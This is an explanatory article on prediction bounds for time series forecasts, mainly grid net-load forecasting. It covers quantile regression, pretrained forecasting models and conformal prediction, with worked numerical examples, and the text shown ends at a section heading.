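# Prediction bounds for time series forecasts: showing operators how uncertainty changes through the day

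## What a prediction bound says, and why its width changes through the day

A time series forecast predicts later values of a quantity recorded at regular intervals, such as a city's hourly electricity demand or the number of calls a hospital takes each day. The most common kind is the point forecast, which gives a single predicted value for each future time. A prediction interval adds a lower and an upper value, called prediction bounds, and a probability, such as 90%, that the actual value will fall between them. Bounds matter most to people who must make commitments before they know the outcome. Power grid operators do this every day, and much of the public record on prediction bounds comes from them.

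The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of the state's grid. Its *day ahead summer report jun 02 2026* (2026) lists one demand forecast and one net load forecast for each hour of June 2, 2026. Net load is demand minus wind and solar output, and gas plants, dams, batteries and imports have to cover it. The net load forecast for hour 13, which starts at noon, is −2,117 MW because wind and solar output should exceed demand then. For hour 21, it is 25,958 MW.

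An operator using that table must decide early how much spare capacity to hold, because some power stations need hours to start. Holding too little risks a shortage, and holding too much means paying plants to stand idle. The table's reserve column adds between 1,500 and 1,959 MW to the demand forecast. According to CAISO's *2025 annual report on market issues and performance*, this reserve is typically a fixed share of forecast demand, a fixed share of forecast solar output or the largest single failure the grid must survive, whichever is greatest. It therefore doesn't estimate how wrong the forecast might be.

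The day-ahead net load forecast can be very wrong. Over 2025, the gap between it and the forecast made shortly before delivery ranged from −7,600 to 6,500 MW. An operator that overestimates the uncertainty buys more reserve than it needs, and one that underestimates it risks a shortage. In July 2026 the Texas grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), acknowledged that its model had mishandled past forecast errors and so understated the uncertainty of net load. ERCOT (2026) estimated that a corrected model would have raised the requirement for two kinds of reserve by about 3,700 MW on average in every hour, which is the output of several large power stations. The mistake caused no reliability problems, so the episode does not settle whether the grid needed the extra reserve.

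### What the two numbers mean

A quantile is the value below which a given share of outcomes falls. If net load in hour 21 stayed under 28,000 MW on 95% of comparable evenings, 28,000 MW would be its 95% quantile. A 90% prediction interval usually runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, and the 90% is called its nominal level. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form, in which the interval at each future step runs from the α/2 quantile to the 1 − α/2 quantile, where α is the chance that the outcome falls outside it.

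An operator worried about a shortage needs only the upper bound, and can set spare capacity to the upper bound minus the point forecast. Because half of the misses fall below the lower bound, where they don't cause a shortage, the upper end of a 90% interval covers 95% of outcomes. Texas sizes regulation, the reserve that corrects small imbalances from moment to moment, in nearly this way. ERCOT (2025) proposed to start from the 95th percentile of past errors, calculated for each hour from cases in the same month of the previous two years when net load exceeded the forecast.

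A prediction bound doesn't show how far an error will exceed it. The 97.5% quantile of California's day-ahead forecast errors in 2025 was about 2,600 MW. An operator who held exactly that much in reserve every hour would have fallen short in 2.5% of hours, or about 219 hours that year, and the largest error was 6,500 MW.

Each hourly interval applies only to its own hour, not to the day as a whole. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) illustrates this with monthly sales. If each month has its own 95% interval, the chance that at least one month falls outside is much greater than 5%. A band that contains all 24 hourly values with the same probability has to be wider.

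### Coverage, width and the trouble with averages

Coverage is the share of actual values that turn out to fall inside their intervals. A forecaster whose 90% intervals have coverage near 90% is well calibrated. Calibration alone is a weak test, though. A band from minus to plus 50,000 MW would have contained every forecast error in California in 2025 and been useless to the operator. Width, the distance from the lower to the upper bound, therefore matters too. Narrow intervals are called sharp, and the aim is the sharpest intervals whose coverage still matches their nominal level.

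CAISO's market monitor, a department that reviews the operator's markets independently, grades the operator's own bounds on coverage, which it calls "accuracy," and on how narrow they are at the target coverage, which it calls "efficiency." The monitor notes in CAISO's *2025 second quarter report on market issues and performance* (2025) that only coverage has an absolute benchmark. Nobody can call a width of 3,000 MW too wide without comparing it with another method's bounds for the same series. Forecasters often make that comparison with the interval score, which is the width plus a penalty for each miss. For a single bound they use pinball loss, an error measure that is smallest on average when the prediction is the chosen quantile.

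Coverage also depends on which hours are counted. Average coverage pools all hours and conditions. Conditional coverage counts only one hour of the day, or one kind of condition that the operator knew about when the forecast was made, such as a cloudy morning. With L and U for the bounds and Y for the actual value, 90% average coverage means P(L ≤ Y ≤ U) = 0.90 over everything together, while 90% conditional coverage by hour means P(L ≤ Y ≤ U | hour) = 0.90 in every hour. Bounds with 90% coverage in every hour also have 90% average coverage, but the reverse isn't guaranteed. An operator at 8 p.m. is relying on conditional coverage, though no method can deliver it for every imaginable condition from limited data.

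### A prediction interval is not a confidence interval

Chatfield distinguishes a confidence interval, which concerns a fixed but unknown quantity such as the long-run mean of the errors, from a prediction interval, which concerns a future value that is still random at the time of the forecast. People often confuse the two terms. CAISO's monitor, for example, writes of a 95% "confidence interval" for an error that has yet to happen, which is a prediction interval under the usual definitions. Hong (2014), in *prediction interval confidence interval*, calls the terms very difficult to tell apart, partly because statisticians and economists follow different standards.

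A prediction interval for a single error is much wider than a confidence interval for the mean error. Suppose a forecaster has 100 past evenings of errors at 8 p.m., and that these errors are normal with a known standard deviation of 300 MW. The mean of 100 errors has a standard error of 300/√100 = 30 MW, so the 90% confidence interval for the mean error is the observed average plus or minus 49 MW. The 90% prediction interval for tomorrow's error must also account for how much a single evening's error varies around the mean, so it is the observed average plus or minus 1.645 × 300 × √(1 + 1/100), or about 496 MW.

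With 10,000 evenings, the confidence interval would shrink to 5 MW either side, while the prediction interval would barely change, to 494 MW either side. More data makes the estimate of the average more precise but doesn't reduce the variation from one evening to the next. If an operator used the 49 MW as a reserve margin, the resulting bounds would contain tomorrow's value about 13% of the time.

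### Why errors follow the clock

Solar power is the clearest example, because panels produce nothing at night and so add no forecast error then. In the June 2 forecast, combined wind and solar output (demand minus net load) is about 22,000 MW in hour 13 and about 4,100 MW in hour 4. A 10% error in that combined forecast would be about 2,200 MW at midday and about 410 MW before dawn.

Ramps add timing errors to the forecast. Demand climbs as people get up and again as they come home, and in California the evening climb coincides with sunset. The forecast net load rises by 8,404 MW between hours 18 and 19 and another 8,342 MW in the next hour. If the climb came 15 minutes early, a forecast with exactly the right shape would still be about 2,100 MW too low. Between hours 3 and 4, net load changes by only 230 MW, so the same timing error would put the forecast off by less than 60 MW.

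Errors in the weather forecast also matter more at some hours than at others. A temperature forecast that is two degrees too low hardly matters on a spring night, but it matters a lot on a hot afternoon, when air conditioners respond to the extra heat. Uncertainty also depends on how much wind is forecast, whatever the hour. *Dispatchable generation capacity required to cover 95% of day-ahead net load*, a chart for the Texas and Midwestern grids, shows that the uncertainty of net load shrinks to that of demand alone when the wind forecast is either zero or at its maximum, and is larger in between. Bounds that vary by hour but ignore the wind forecast would therefore be too wide on the stillest and windiest days and too narrow on many others.

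The width of a bound also depends on lead time, the time between making a forecast and the moment it predicts. Chatfield notes that errors grow with lead time for nearly all methods, because the errors of each step accumulate. For exponential smoothing, a simple method that averages the latest value with the previous forecast, the variance of the error h steps ahead is [1 + (h − 1)α²]σ², where σ² is the variance one step ahead and α is the weight on the latest value. With α at 0.5, the standard deviation 24 steps ahead is 2.6 times the one-step figure. The growth isn't always steady. In a version of the Holt-Winters method, which handles trend and season, the seasonal swing multiplies the level of the series, and the intervals can widen towards a seasonal peak and narrow after it.

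When a forecaster issues a whole day's forecasts at once, lead time increases with the hour of the day, so their effects are hard to separate. A forecast made at 10 a.m. for the following day has a lead time of 14 hours for the first hour and 37 for the last. Even a half-hour difference in lead time can affect coverage. For one of its hourly tests, CAISO estimated bounds from the errors of forecasts made 45 to 55 minutes ahead, then applied them to four quarter-hours forecast 47.5 to 102.5 minutes ahead. The target was 95% coverage, but CAISO's monitor measured between 88% and 92% across the grid areas in the western market, with coverage falling from the first quarter-hour to the last. The monitor attributed much of the shortfall to the mismatch in lead time.

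The same monitor simulated how much California would need to add to its day-ahead forecast to reach the 97.5% level. For 2025, the addition averaged 2,224 MW over all hours and 2,857 MW over the eight peak hours of morning and evening. That implies an average of roughly 1,900 MW over the other sixteen hours, so the addition was about 50% larger in the peak hours.

### What a constant band gets wrong

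A made-up example shows the drawback of using one width all day. The day has three equal parts, and the forecast errors are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 100 MW in the calm part, 200 MW in the moderate part and 300 MW in the volatile part. A forecaster who pools all the errors finds that 90% of them are within about 360 MW of zero. The operator then draws a band of plus or minus 360 MW around the forecast for every hour.

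| Part of the day | Standard deviation | Coverage of ±360 MW | Band that covers 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 100 MW | about 100% | ±165 MW |
| Middling | 200 MW | 93% | ±329 MW |
| Volatile | 300 MW | 77% | ±494 MW |
| Whole day | | about 90% | ±329 MW on average |

The 360 MW band has the right coverage on average. In the volatile part, however, 360 MW is only 1.2 standard deviations, and a normally distributed error stays within that range 77% of the time. Half of the misses are shortages, so net load exceeds the upper bound in about 11.5% of those hours, rather than the 5% the operator expected. This is about 336 hours a year instead of 146. In the calm part, the margin is more than twice as large as necessary.

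The forecaster multiplies each standard deviation by 1.645 to cover 90% in each part of the day, which gives the last column. The average margin falls about 9%, from 360 to 329 MW, so the operator holds less reserve over the day but has more of it when errors are large.

The forecaster would not have chosen those bands by minimizing width alone. Margins of 204, 333 and 420 MW also cover 90% of all hours and average only 319 MW, but they cover 96%, 90% and 84% in the three parts. A method can reach the same average coverage with narrower bands by covering fewer of the volatile hours, where each extra percentage point of coverage requires the most megawatts. A method that looks best on average coverage and average width can therefore still have too little coverage in the hours the operator cares about. The example is also easier than real forecasting, because its forecaster knows the three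 standard deviations and real forecasters have to estimate them.

Few people would still defend the constant band after that, but there is disagreement about what should replace it. Some want the forecasting model to produce the bounds along with the forecast, while others trust only bounds measured from past forecast errors, whatever model produced the forecasts. People also disagree about whether a control-room operator should read the bounds and use judgement, or a fixed rule should turn the upper bound into a reserve requirement. The evidence on both disputes concerns whether bounds that hold on average also hold at each hour, whether better calibration reduces point accuracy, and whether people make better decisions when they see the bounds than when they see a single number.

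## The case for letting the forecasting model state its own bounds

Much of what makes a forecast unreliable is known a day ahead. A forecaster who issues tomorrow's net load forecast at 10 a.m. already knows the time of sunset, the expected temperature, cloud and wind, and the forecast level of net load. Errors vary with these conditions, so a model that takes them as inputs can predict the likely size of its error as well as net load. People who hold this view think the model should produce the bounds as part of the forecast, widening or narrowing them with the same inputs.

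Another argument for using a model is that sorting past errors into bins can leave too few errors in each bin to set a reliable bound. Suppose a forecaster sorts two years of hourly errors by hour of the day and by three levels each of temperature, cloud and wind. That makes 24 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 648 bins for 17,520 hours, or an average of 27 errors per bin. Only one or two of those 27 would lie above a 95% upper bound, so a single unusual day could move the bound a long way. A model avoids this problem by using all the hours at once to estimate an assumed relationship, such as errors spreading out steadily as cloud increases, but its bounds may be wrong if the assumption is.

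### Quantile regression

An ordinary regression estimates the average outcome for given inputs. Quantile regression estimates a chosen quantile instead, so two fits, at 5% and 95%, give a 90% interval whose width can change with every input. The technical difference is the error measure, which is pinball loss instead of squared error. For an actual value y, a predicted quantile q and a level τ, the loss is:

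- τ(y − q) if y is at or above q
- (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

With τ at 0.95, the loss is 0.95 for each megawatt by which net load exceeds the bound and 0.05 for each megawatt by which it falls below. A forecaster who minimizes the total loss therefore sets the bound high, but not so high that the small penalties on ordinary days outweigh the large ones on bad days.

The q that minimizes the average loss is the τ quantile. A small increase in q reduces the loss at rate τ if the outcome is above q and increases it at rate 1 − τ if the outcome is below q. Let F(q) be the probability that the outcome is at or below q. The slope of the average loss is −τ(1 − F(q)) + (1 − τ)F(q), which simplifies to F(q) − τ. This slope is negative when F(q) is less than τ and positive when F(q) is greater, so the average loss is smallest where F(q) = τ.

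The size of a miss doesn't affect that slope. Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toto 2.0* that an error ten times larger than another pulls on the estimate equally hard, whereas under squared error it would pull ten times harder. A faulty meter reading therefore can't move the bound far, but the bound also gives no information about how large the misses are.

The hour and the weather are inputs, as in any regression. In the linear version, the quantile is an intercept plus the sum of each input times its coefficient, with a separate set of coefficients for each level τ. The forecaster can give each hour its own on/off variable, or use a smooth curve that repeats every 24 hours. Temperature usually needs a curve as well, since both cold and heat raise demand. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) writes the general form as Q(x) = Φ(x)ᵀβ(τ),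 where Φ(x) is the list of transformed inputs and β(τ) the coefficients. Including the product of cloud cover and an hour variable as an input allows the model to widen the interval for cloud at noon but not at midnight. California's grid operator uses quantile regression in setting some of its reserve requirements.

In a made-up example, a forecaster has the errors in the 1 p.m. net load forecast (actual minus forecast) for seven clear and seven overcast days, and wants an upper bound at the 80% quantile.

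| Sky | Errors (MW) | 80% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | −300, −150, −50, 0, 100, 250, 400 | 250 |
| Overcast | −900, −400, −100, 200, 500, 1,000, 1,800 | 1,000 |

For the overcast days, the total pinball loss is 2,080 with a margin of 500 MW, 1,780 with 1,000 MW, and 2,100 with 1,800 MW. The loss is lowest at 1,000 MW, where six of the seven errors are at or below the margin. With cloud coded as 0 for clear and 1 for overcast, the fitted equation is margin = 250 + 750 × cloud.

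Pooling all 14 errors would give a single margin of 500 MW, which covers the error on all seven clear days but only five of the seven overcast days. The equation's margins cover the error on six of the seven days of each type. For a half-overcast day the equation gives 625 MW, but that number depends entirely on the assumption of a straight line, because the forecaster's data include no half-overcast days.

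### When quantiles cross

Because the forecaster fits each level separately, two of the lines can cross. Suppose the 90% quantile of the error is 400 MW plus 0.10 times the wind forecast, and the 95% quantile is 700 MW plus 0.05 times the wind forecast. At 2,000 MW of wind, the quantiles are 600 and 800 MW, in the correct order. At 8,000 MW, they are 1,200 and 1,100 MW, so the order is reversed. Taken literally, 95% of errors are below 1,100 MW but only 90% are below 1,200 MW, so the chance of an error between the two is minus 5%.

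The usual repair is to sort the quantiles after the model has produced them, as Khwaja and colleagues do in Toto 2.0. Here, sorting would swap the two numbers, which removes the contradiction without fixing its cause. *Bayesian Quantile Deep Echo State Networks for Nonlinear Time Series* (2026) notes that finding no crossings after the repair doesn't show how badly the original curves crossed, and recommends measuring how far the repair moved them. In the example, each line moves 100 MW, a sign that neither estimate is reliable on very windy days.

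Other forecasters build the model so that its quantiles can't cross. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), in *t0*, predict the lowest quantile directly and get each higher one by adding an increment to the one below. The increment is log(1 + eᵘ), which is positive for any network output u. *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity* (2026) uses the same construction. This guarantees that the quantiles are in the right order, but they can still all be too high or too close together.

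### Predicting the spread of a full distribution

The forecaster can assume a distribution for the errors and have the model predict that distribution's parameters, instead of fitting each quantile. The standard version, Gaussian regression with varying variance, uses the inputs to predict a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each hour, and the 90% interval is μ ± 1.645σ. The model usually predicts the logarithm of σ, which keeps σ positive. If σ is 200 MW under a clear sky and 800 MW under an overcast one, the interval extends 329 MW on either side of the mean in the first case and 1,316 MW in the second.

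Maximum likelihood fitting minimizes log σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²) over past data. The first term penalizes wide distributions, and the second penalizes errors that are large relative to the predicted spread. For a set of hours that share one σ, the best σ² is the average squared error in those hours. Training the mean and the variance together can make the point forecast μ less accurate.

Fitting a single assumed distribution gives every quantile, including extreme ones, and the quantiles never cross. However, they all depend on the assumed shape. Perez-Diaz and colleagues note that the right family of distributions makes efficient use of the data, while the wrong one biases the estimates and makes the intervals' coverage unreliable.

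California's 2025 errors show how much the distribution's shape can matter. The largest was 6,500 MW. A normal distribution centred on zero with the same 97.5% quantile as that year's errors has a standard deviation of about 1,330 MW, and it would produce an error that large about once in 240 years of hourly forecasts. Pooling calm and volatile hours produces more extreme values than a single normal distribution even when each hour's errors are normal, so this mismatch doesn't prove that errors at any given hour depart from the normal shape. The effect of pooling is a reason to let σ vary, but a forecaster who models the spread well may still need a distribution with heavier tails.

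Weather forecasting offers a more direct measure of how uncertain a particular day is. Weather services run an ensemble, which is the same simulation repeated many times from slightly different starting conditions. When the runs stay close together, the weather is probably predictable, and when they diverge, it probably isn't. A regression introduced in 2004 for temperature forecasts at individual sites, originally to help price weather derivatives, uses this spread to calculate the forecast's variance. If the ensemble has mean m and standard deviation s, the forecast is a normal distribution with mean a + bm and variance c + ds².

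Here c is the constant part of the uncertainty, estimated from past errors, and d controls how much the day's spread adds. If a fit to past temperatures gives c = 1 and d = 0.8, the 90% interval extends about 1.8 °C either side of the mean on a settled day, when s is 0.5 °C, and about 3.4 °C on an unsettled day, when s is 2 °C. The method assumes that the spread is related to the error, and the strength of that relationship varies with the weather system, the lead time and the quantity being forecast. If the spread is uninformative, the fitted d is near zero and the interval's width is nearly constant. Later work extended the approach to wind and rain.

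### Respecting zero and installed capacity

A normal distribution has no limits, so its prediction intervals can include output that a power station cannot produce. If a wind farm's forecast is 50 MW with a standard deviation of 100 MW, the lower end of a 90% interval is −114 MW. Pierrot and Pinson (2023), in *On tracking varying bounds when forecasting bounded time series*, describe wind output as lying between zero and the farm's capacity, and solar output as lying between zero and a maximum that changes with the time of day and year. They list the beta distribution, truncated distributions and transformed normal distributions as suitable alternatives.

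In the simplest transformed version, the forecaster divides output by capacity to get a share p, transforms it to log(p/(1 − p)), and assumes the result is normally distributed. Reversing the transformation always gives a number between zero and capacity. For a 100 MW farm with a standard deviation of 1 on the transformed scale, a median forecast of 50 MW gives a 90% interval from 16 to 84 MW. A median of 90 MW gives an interval from 63 to 98 MW, which is half as wide and extends much further below the median than above it. Uncertainty in the Texas and Midwestern net load data is likewise greatest at middling wind forecasts.

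Quantile regression is simpler to use here. A forecaster can cut off any wind or solar bound at zero or at capacity without losing coverage, because actual output can't fall outside those limits. Net load can be negative, as California's midday forecast shows, so the limits apply to the wind and solar forecasts that go into it.

The upper limit can also change without anyone telling the forecaster. When a grid operator orders a wind farm to reduce output, the farm's real maximum drops below its installed capacity. Pierrot and Pinson therefore treat the limit as another parameter and update it as readings arrive. They applied this to ten-minute-ahead forecasts for Anholt, an offshore wind farm in Denmark.

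### From one network per dataset to pretrained models

Researchers have since built neural networks for both approaches. Amazon's DeepAR processes a series one step at a time, outputs the parameters of a distribution at each step and samples possible futures from these distributions. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, published in 2021, is trained to minimize pinball loss and outputs several quantiles for every future step. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) notes that the same transformer can produce means, quantiles, a density or samples, depending on its last layer and its loss. Both older networks, DeepAR and the Temporal Fusion Transformer, need training on the forecaster's own data.

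A pretrained forecasting model doesn't. Its developers train it once on many unrelated series, and users then apply it to a new one without refitting, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. Chronos-2, Amazon's model of this kind, shows how a network can produce bounds in megawatts for a grid that was never in its training data. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, describe the procedure:

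1. The software subtracts the mean of the series' history from each value and divides by the standard deviation. It then applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, which compresses extreme values.
2. It cuts the result into patches of 16 readings and marks each reading's position in time and whether it is missing.
3. Future hours get patches too. A temperature forecast fills its own slots, and the slots for future net load stay blank.
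4. The network alternates between layers that combine information across time within one series and layers that combine information across related series at the same time. This is how the past link between temperature and demand affects tomorrow's forecast.
5. The last layer outputs 21 quantiles for each blank slot, and the software reverses the scaling.

If the history has a mean of 20,000 MW and a standard deviation of 4,000 MW, and the network outputs 0.9 for the 95% quantile, the upper bound is 20,000 + 4,000 × sinh(0.9), or about 24,100 MW. The conversion preserves order, so if 95% of outcomes fall below a value on the network's scale, 95% also fall below the converted value in megawatts.

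None of these steps changes the network's parameters. The network learned how wide to make the interval by minimizing pinball loss in training, on roughly 50 million series derived from real data and more than 20 million synthetic ones. Spacing the quantiles further apart reduced the loss for the kinds of histories that tended to precede large surprises.

Ansari and colleagues' examples fit the argument that known causes should set the width. When a shop closed for a long period, Chronos-2 produced wide intervals from the sales history alone, and narrow ones when the inputs also included whether the shop was open. When they gave it a schedule of permanent promotions, which the shop had never tried, the interval widened considerably. In an electricity demand example, adding air temperature, dew point and air pressure reduced the error, most of all when the future values were available. The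 developers chose these individual series as illustrations, so the examples show that the width can respond to causes but don't establish how often it responds correctly.

In the electricity example, the grid operator has only a forecast of tomorrow's temperature, whereas a shop knows its opening days in advance. If the history pairs demand with recorded temperatures but the future slots contain forecast temperatures, the inputs don't reflect the error in the weather forecast, and the bounds will tend to be too narrow. Using archived weather forecasts for the past days as well would avoid this.

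### What the current models can supply

Several newer models compete with Chronos-2. Google's *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026), introduced in August, also accepts known future inputs and forecasts all the steps in one pass. Its point forecast is its 50% quantile, according to *Foundation or Formula?* (2026). Toto 2.0 comes from Datadog, a company that monitors software systems. Its predecessor output a mixture of Student's t distributions, which have heavier tails than the normal. Khwaja and colleagues replaced the mixture with quantiles because training became unstable as the models grew. Podest, Pichler and colleagues (2026) designed *TiRex-2* for forecasts that need constant updating. It also outputs quantiles, and adding new readings takes the same amount of computation however long the history is.

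Most of these models stop short of the levels that grid operators use:

| Model | Quantiles for each step | Widest interval without extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 21, from 1% to 99% | 98% |
| TimesFM-3 | 9, from 10% to 90% | 80% |
| Toto 2.0 | 9, from 10% to 90% | 80% |
| t0-alpha | 5, from 10% to 90% | 80% |

Three of the four models can't directly supply a 90% interval or the upper quantiles used by Texas (95%) and California's market monitor (97.5%). Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that t0-alpha isn't trained to place quantiles beyond the 10% and 90% levels, and Perez-Diaz and colleagues call extrapolation to such levels unreliable without retraining. Chronos-2 outputs the 95% quantile directly but has to interpolate the 97.5% one linearly between the 95% and 99% quantiles. For a normal distribution, that would put the upper bound about 6% too far from the centre.

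Public rankings don't test those levels either. The score on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks, averages pinball loss over the nine levels from 10% to 90%. TimesFM-3 leads the pretrained models with a score of 0.456 against 0.485 for Chronos-2 in Meyer and colleagues' table, where lower is better and repeating the value from one season earlier scores 1. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) also put TimesFM-3 first for point accuracy in most categories. A grid operator who wants a 95% upper bound might reasonably choose Chronos-2 despite its lower rank.

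The form of the output matters as much as the quantile levels. A point forecast has no bounds until the forecaster adds them from past errors. Quantiles give bounds for each hour at the trained levels, and a parametric distribution gives them at any level if its shape is right. Neither describes how one hour's error relates to the next hour's. Suppose net load has a 5% chance of exceeding its upper bound in each of two evening hours. The chance of exceeding it at least once is 5% if the two always happen together and 10% if they never do, yet the hourly quantiles are identical in both cases. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that infinitely many patterns of dependence between hours are consistent with the same hourly distributions.

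Sampled paths solve that problem. Each path is one possible version of the whole day, so an operator can count the paths in which a battery runs out or the evening climb exceeds what the gas plants can follow. An operator can also compute hourly quantiles from the paths, but can't build paths from hourly quantiles without assuming how the hours depend on one another. Diffusion models, which generate samples by gradually removing noise, are a recent way to draw such paths. Pretrained models have nevertheless tended to move towards quantiles, which take less computation. Chronos-2, for example, no longer samples paths as the original Chronos did.

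### When the model is wrong

One objection is that the same mistakes can affect both the forecast and its bounds. A model that doesn't account for the growth of rooftop solar will forecast net load too high on sunny afternoons, and may put a narrow interval around the wrong number. Perez-Diaz and colleagues observe that a model's bounds describe the uncertainty within the model, and guarantee coverage on real data only if the model is perfectly specified, which they say no pretrained model is.

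*Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of uncertainty that an operator would want the bounds to include. One is the randomness that remains even with a good model, such as the effect of passing clouds. The other is a lack of knowledge, because the training data contain few similar days or the system has changed. Quantile regression measures the first kind but largely misses the second, and it does not guarantee coverage with a finite amount of data.

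Minimizing pinball loss almost automatically produces good coverage on the training data, so that coverage doesn't answer the objection. In the cloud example, six of seven errors were at or below each margin because the fit placed the margins there. A flexible network can also fit noise in its training data, which makes its errors smaller there than they will be on new days.

Defenders reply that anyone can check the bounds by holding back some months of data and measuring the coverage at each hour, then refit the model if the coverage is off. A river forecasting test gives some idea of what refitting can do. Ansari and colleagues applied Chronos-2 to 1,582 German river basins and scored it on a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast. Its median score was 0.15 from past flow alone and 0.68 with weather inputs, compared with 0.90 for a group of networks built for the task. After further training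 on the river data, Chronos-2 matched those networks. In the basin the paper plots, the interval also became much narrower around the actual flow. However, the scores measure point accuracy, and a narrower interval in one basin isn't evidence of correct coverage.

The reply is convincing for conditions that recur often enough for a forecaster to check the bounds. It is much weaker for a heat wave hotter than any in the data, where the bounds can't be checked in advance. Sorting past errors wouldn't help there, since none come from such a day, while a model might at least widen its bounds when the inputs are unusual. For ordinary days, a forecaster can keep the model's hour-by-hour pattern and adjust the width until it matches the errors on held-back data. The bounds then depend partly on past errors, and some forecasters would rather rely on those errors from the start.

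## The case for measuring bounds from past errors

A forecaster with two years of day-ahead forecasts and their outcomes can measure how wrong the forecasts were without knowing whether they came from a neural network, a spreadsheet or an engineer's judgement. Bounds built from these past errors require no trust in the model, so some people prefer them to an interval that may share the model's mistakes.

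Measuring bounds from past errors is also practical because many forecasts arrive as single numbers from software the user can't open. For example, *conformalForecast* (Wang and Girolimetto, 2026) adds intervals to electricity price forecasts that Australia's market operator publishes without any. Most methods of this kind belong to conformal prediction, a family that sets the width of an interval from errors on data not used to fit the model.

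### From a list of errors to an interval

The basic version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. The forecaster fits the model on one part of the history and holds back a later part, which contains m forecasts and their outcomes.
2. The forecaster sorts the m absolute errors from smallest to largest.
3. With α as the accepted chance of a miss, k is (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. The k-th smallest absolute error becomes the margin on either side of each new forecast.

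Suppose a forecaster holds back 19 evenings and wants a 90% interval, so k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. The sorted errors, in megawatts, are 40, 60, 90, 110, 150, 170, 210, 230, 260, 300, 330, 370, 410, 450, 520, 590, 680, 790 and 1,150. The 18th is 790, so a forecast of 26,000 MW gets an interval from 25,210 to 26,790 MW.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) explains that the guarantee comes from counting ranks. If tomorrow's error and the 19 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 is equally likely, then tomorrow's error has a 1 in 20 chance of taking each rank from smallest to largest. It falls outside the interval only if it ranks 19th or 20th, so the chance of a miss is 10%. In general, coverage is k/(m + 1), and rounding k up keeps this at or above 1 − α.

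That argument holds for any model and any shape of error distribution. A poor model has large errors and so gets a wide interval, but its coverage is the same as a good model's. The record of past errors must be long enough, however. With only eight errors, k would be 9, which is more than the number of errors available, so no finite margin could guarantee 90% coverage. A one-sided bound at 97.5%, the level California's market monitor uses, needs at least 39 errors.

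An absolute error doesn't show whether the forecast was too high or too low. A forecaster who needs only an upper bound can sort the signed errors instead, much as Texas does for its regulation reserve.

If the forecaster pools errors from all hours, the margin is the same at 4 a.m. as at 8 p.m., and the bounds have the faults of any constant band. To avoid these faults, the forecaster can keep a separate record of errors for each hour or start from an interval whose width already varies.

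### Correcting bounds that already vary

Yaniv Romano, Evan Patterson and Emmanuel Candès introduced conformalized quantile regression in 2019. The forecaster first fits a lower bound L and an upper bound U by quantile regression, so the width can follow the hour and the weather. Each held-back outcome y then gets a score:

s = max(L − y, y − U)

An outcome outside the interval scores its distance from the bound it crossed, and an outcome inside scores minus its distance from the nearer bound. If the interval is 24,000 to 27,000 MW, an outcome of 27,300 MW scores 300 and an outcome of 26,800 MW scores −200. The forecaster takes the k-th smallest score, S, and moves the bounds from L and U to L − S and U + S.

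With S at 250 MW, the interval becomes 23,750 to 27,250 MW. If the model's intervals were too wide, S is negative and the adjustment narrows them. The ranking argument applies to the scores as it did to the errors, so the coverage guarantee holds even if the quantile regression was poor.

The correction is the same number of megawatts in every hour. Adding 250 MW at each end nearly doubles the width of a 600 MW interval at night, but widens a 3,000 MW evening interval by only a sixth. If the model had understated the uncertainty only in the evening, the corrected intervals would have the right coverage on average, but they would be too wide at night and still too narrow in the evening.

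In *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting*, Gangwar, Bains and Brahma (2026) calculate the margin by multiplying instead of adding. They forecast sunlight and wind speed 1 to 12 hours ahead at four sites, using seven versions of a decision-tree model, each trained on its own random resample of the data. The forecast is the average of the seven predictions, and their standard deviation measures how much they differ. They divide each error on held-back data by the standard deviation at that time, choose a threshold from the results, and multiply it by the standard deviation in each new hour to get the margin. They set separate thresholds for errors above and below the forecast and, for solar, for each clock hour.

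Over a ten-day period at De Bilt in the Netherlands, the solar intervals narrow almost to zero at night and on steady clear days, and widen when daytime weather is changeable. Gangwar and colleagues scored the solar forecasts only in daylight, so the coverage figures exclude the night.

Scaling the margins and separating the two sides cut the interval score for solar forecasts one hour ahead by 29% compared with a constant width around the same seven-version forecast, and coverage stayed at the 95% target. For wind speed, it made the score 11% worse at 6 hours ahead and 13% worse at 12 hours. Disagreement between the versions was evidently a poorer guide to errors in the wind forecast. Gangwar and colleagues then added group thresholds and a final adjustment to the width, which repaired the wind scores but made the one-hour solar intervals about 9% wider without improving their score.

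### Why the order of events matters

Time series are rarely exchangeable. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who calculates a narrow band from errors held back during a long mild spell, then has to use it just after a heat spike. Hot days tend to follow hot days, so the next error isn't a random draw from the mild-spell errors. In another example, a website's traffic triples permanently after a viral video, but all the held-back errors come from before the increase.

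These two failures are not equally harmful. Stocker and colleagues show that coverage falls only slightly short of the nominal level if the distribution of errors is stable and their dependence fades quickly. They regard a change in the distribution as the real problem, and their result offers little protection against it. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) extends the finding of a small shortfall to some series whose errors stay correlated over very long periods. In simulations of four kinds of dependence, the coverage of its 90% intervals was between 88.8% and 91.2%.

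For net load, the most predictable change in the distribution of errors is the daily cycle. A forecaster removes most of it by keeping a separate record of errors for each clock hour and comparing 8 p.m. errors only with other 8 p.m. errors. Some forecasters also give more weight to errors from similar conditions. Neither approach accounts for slow changes such as the growth of rooftop solar, which affect every error at a given hour.

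### Twelve years of New York load

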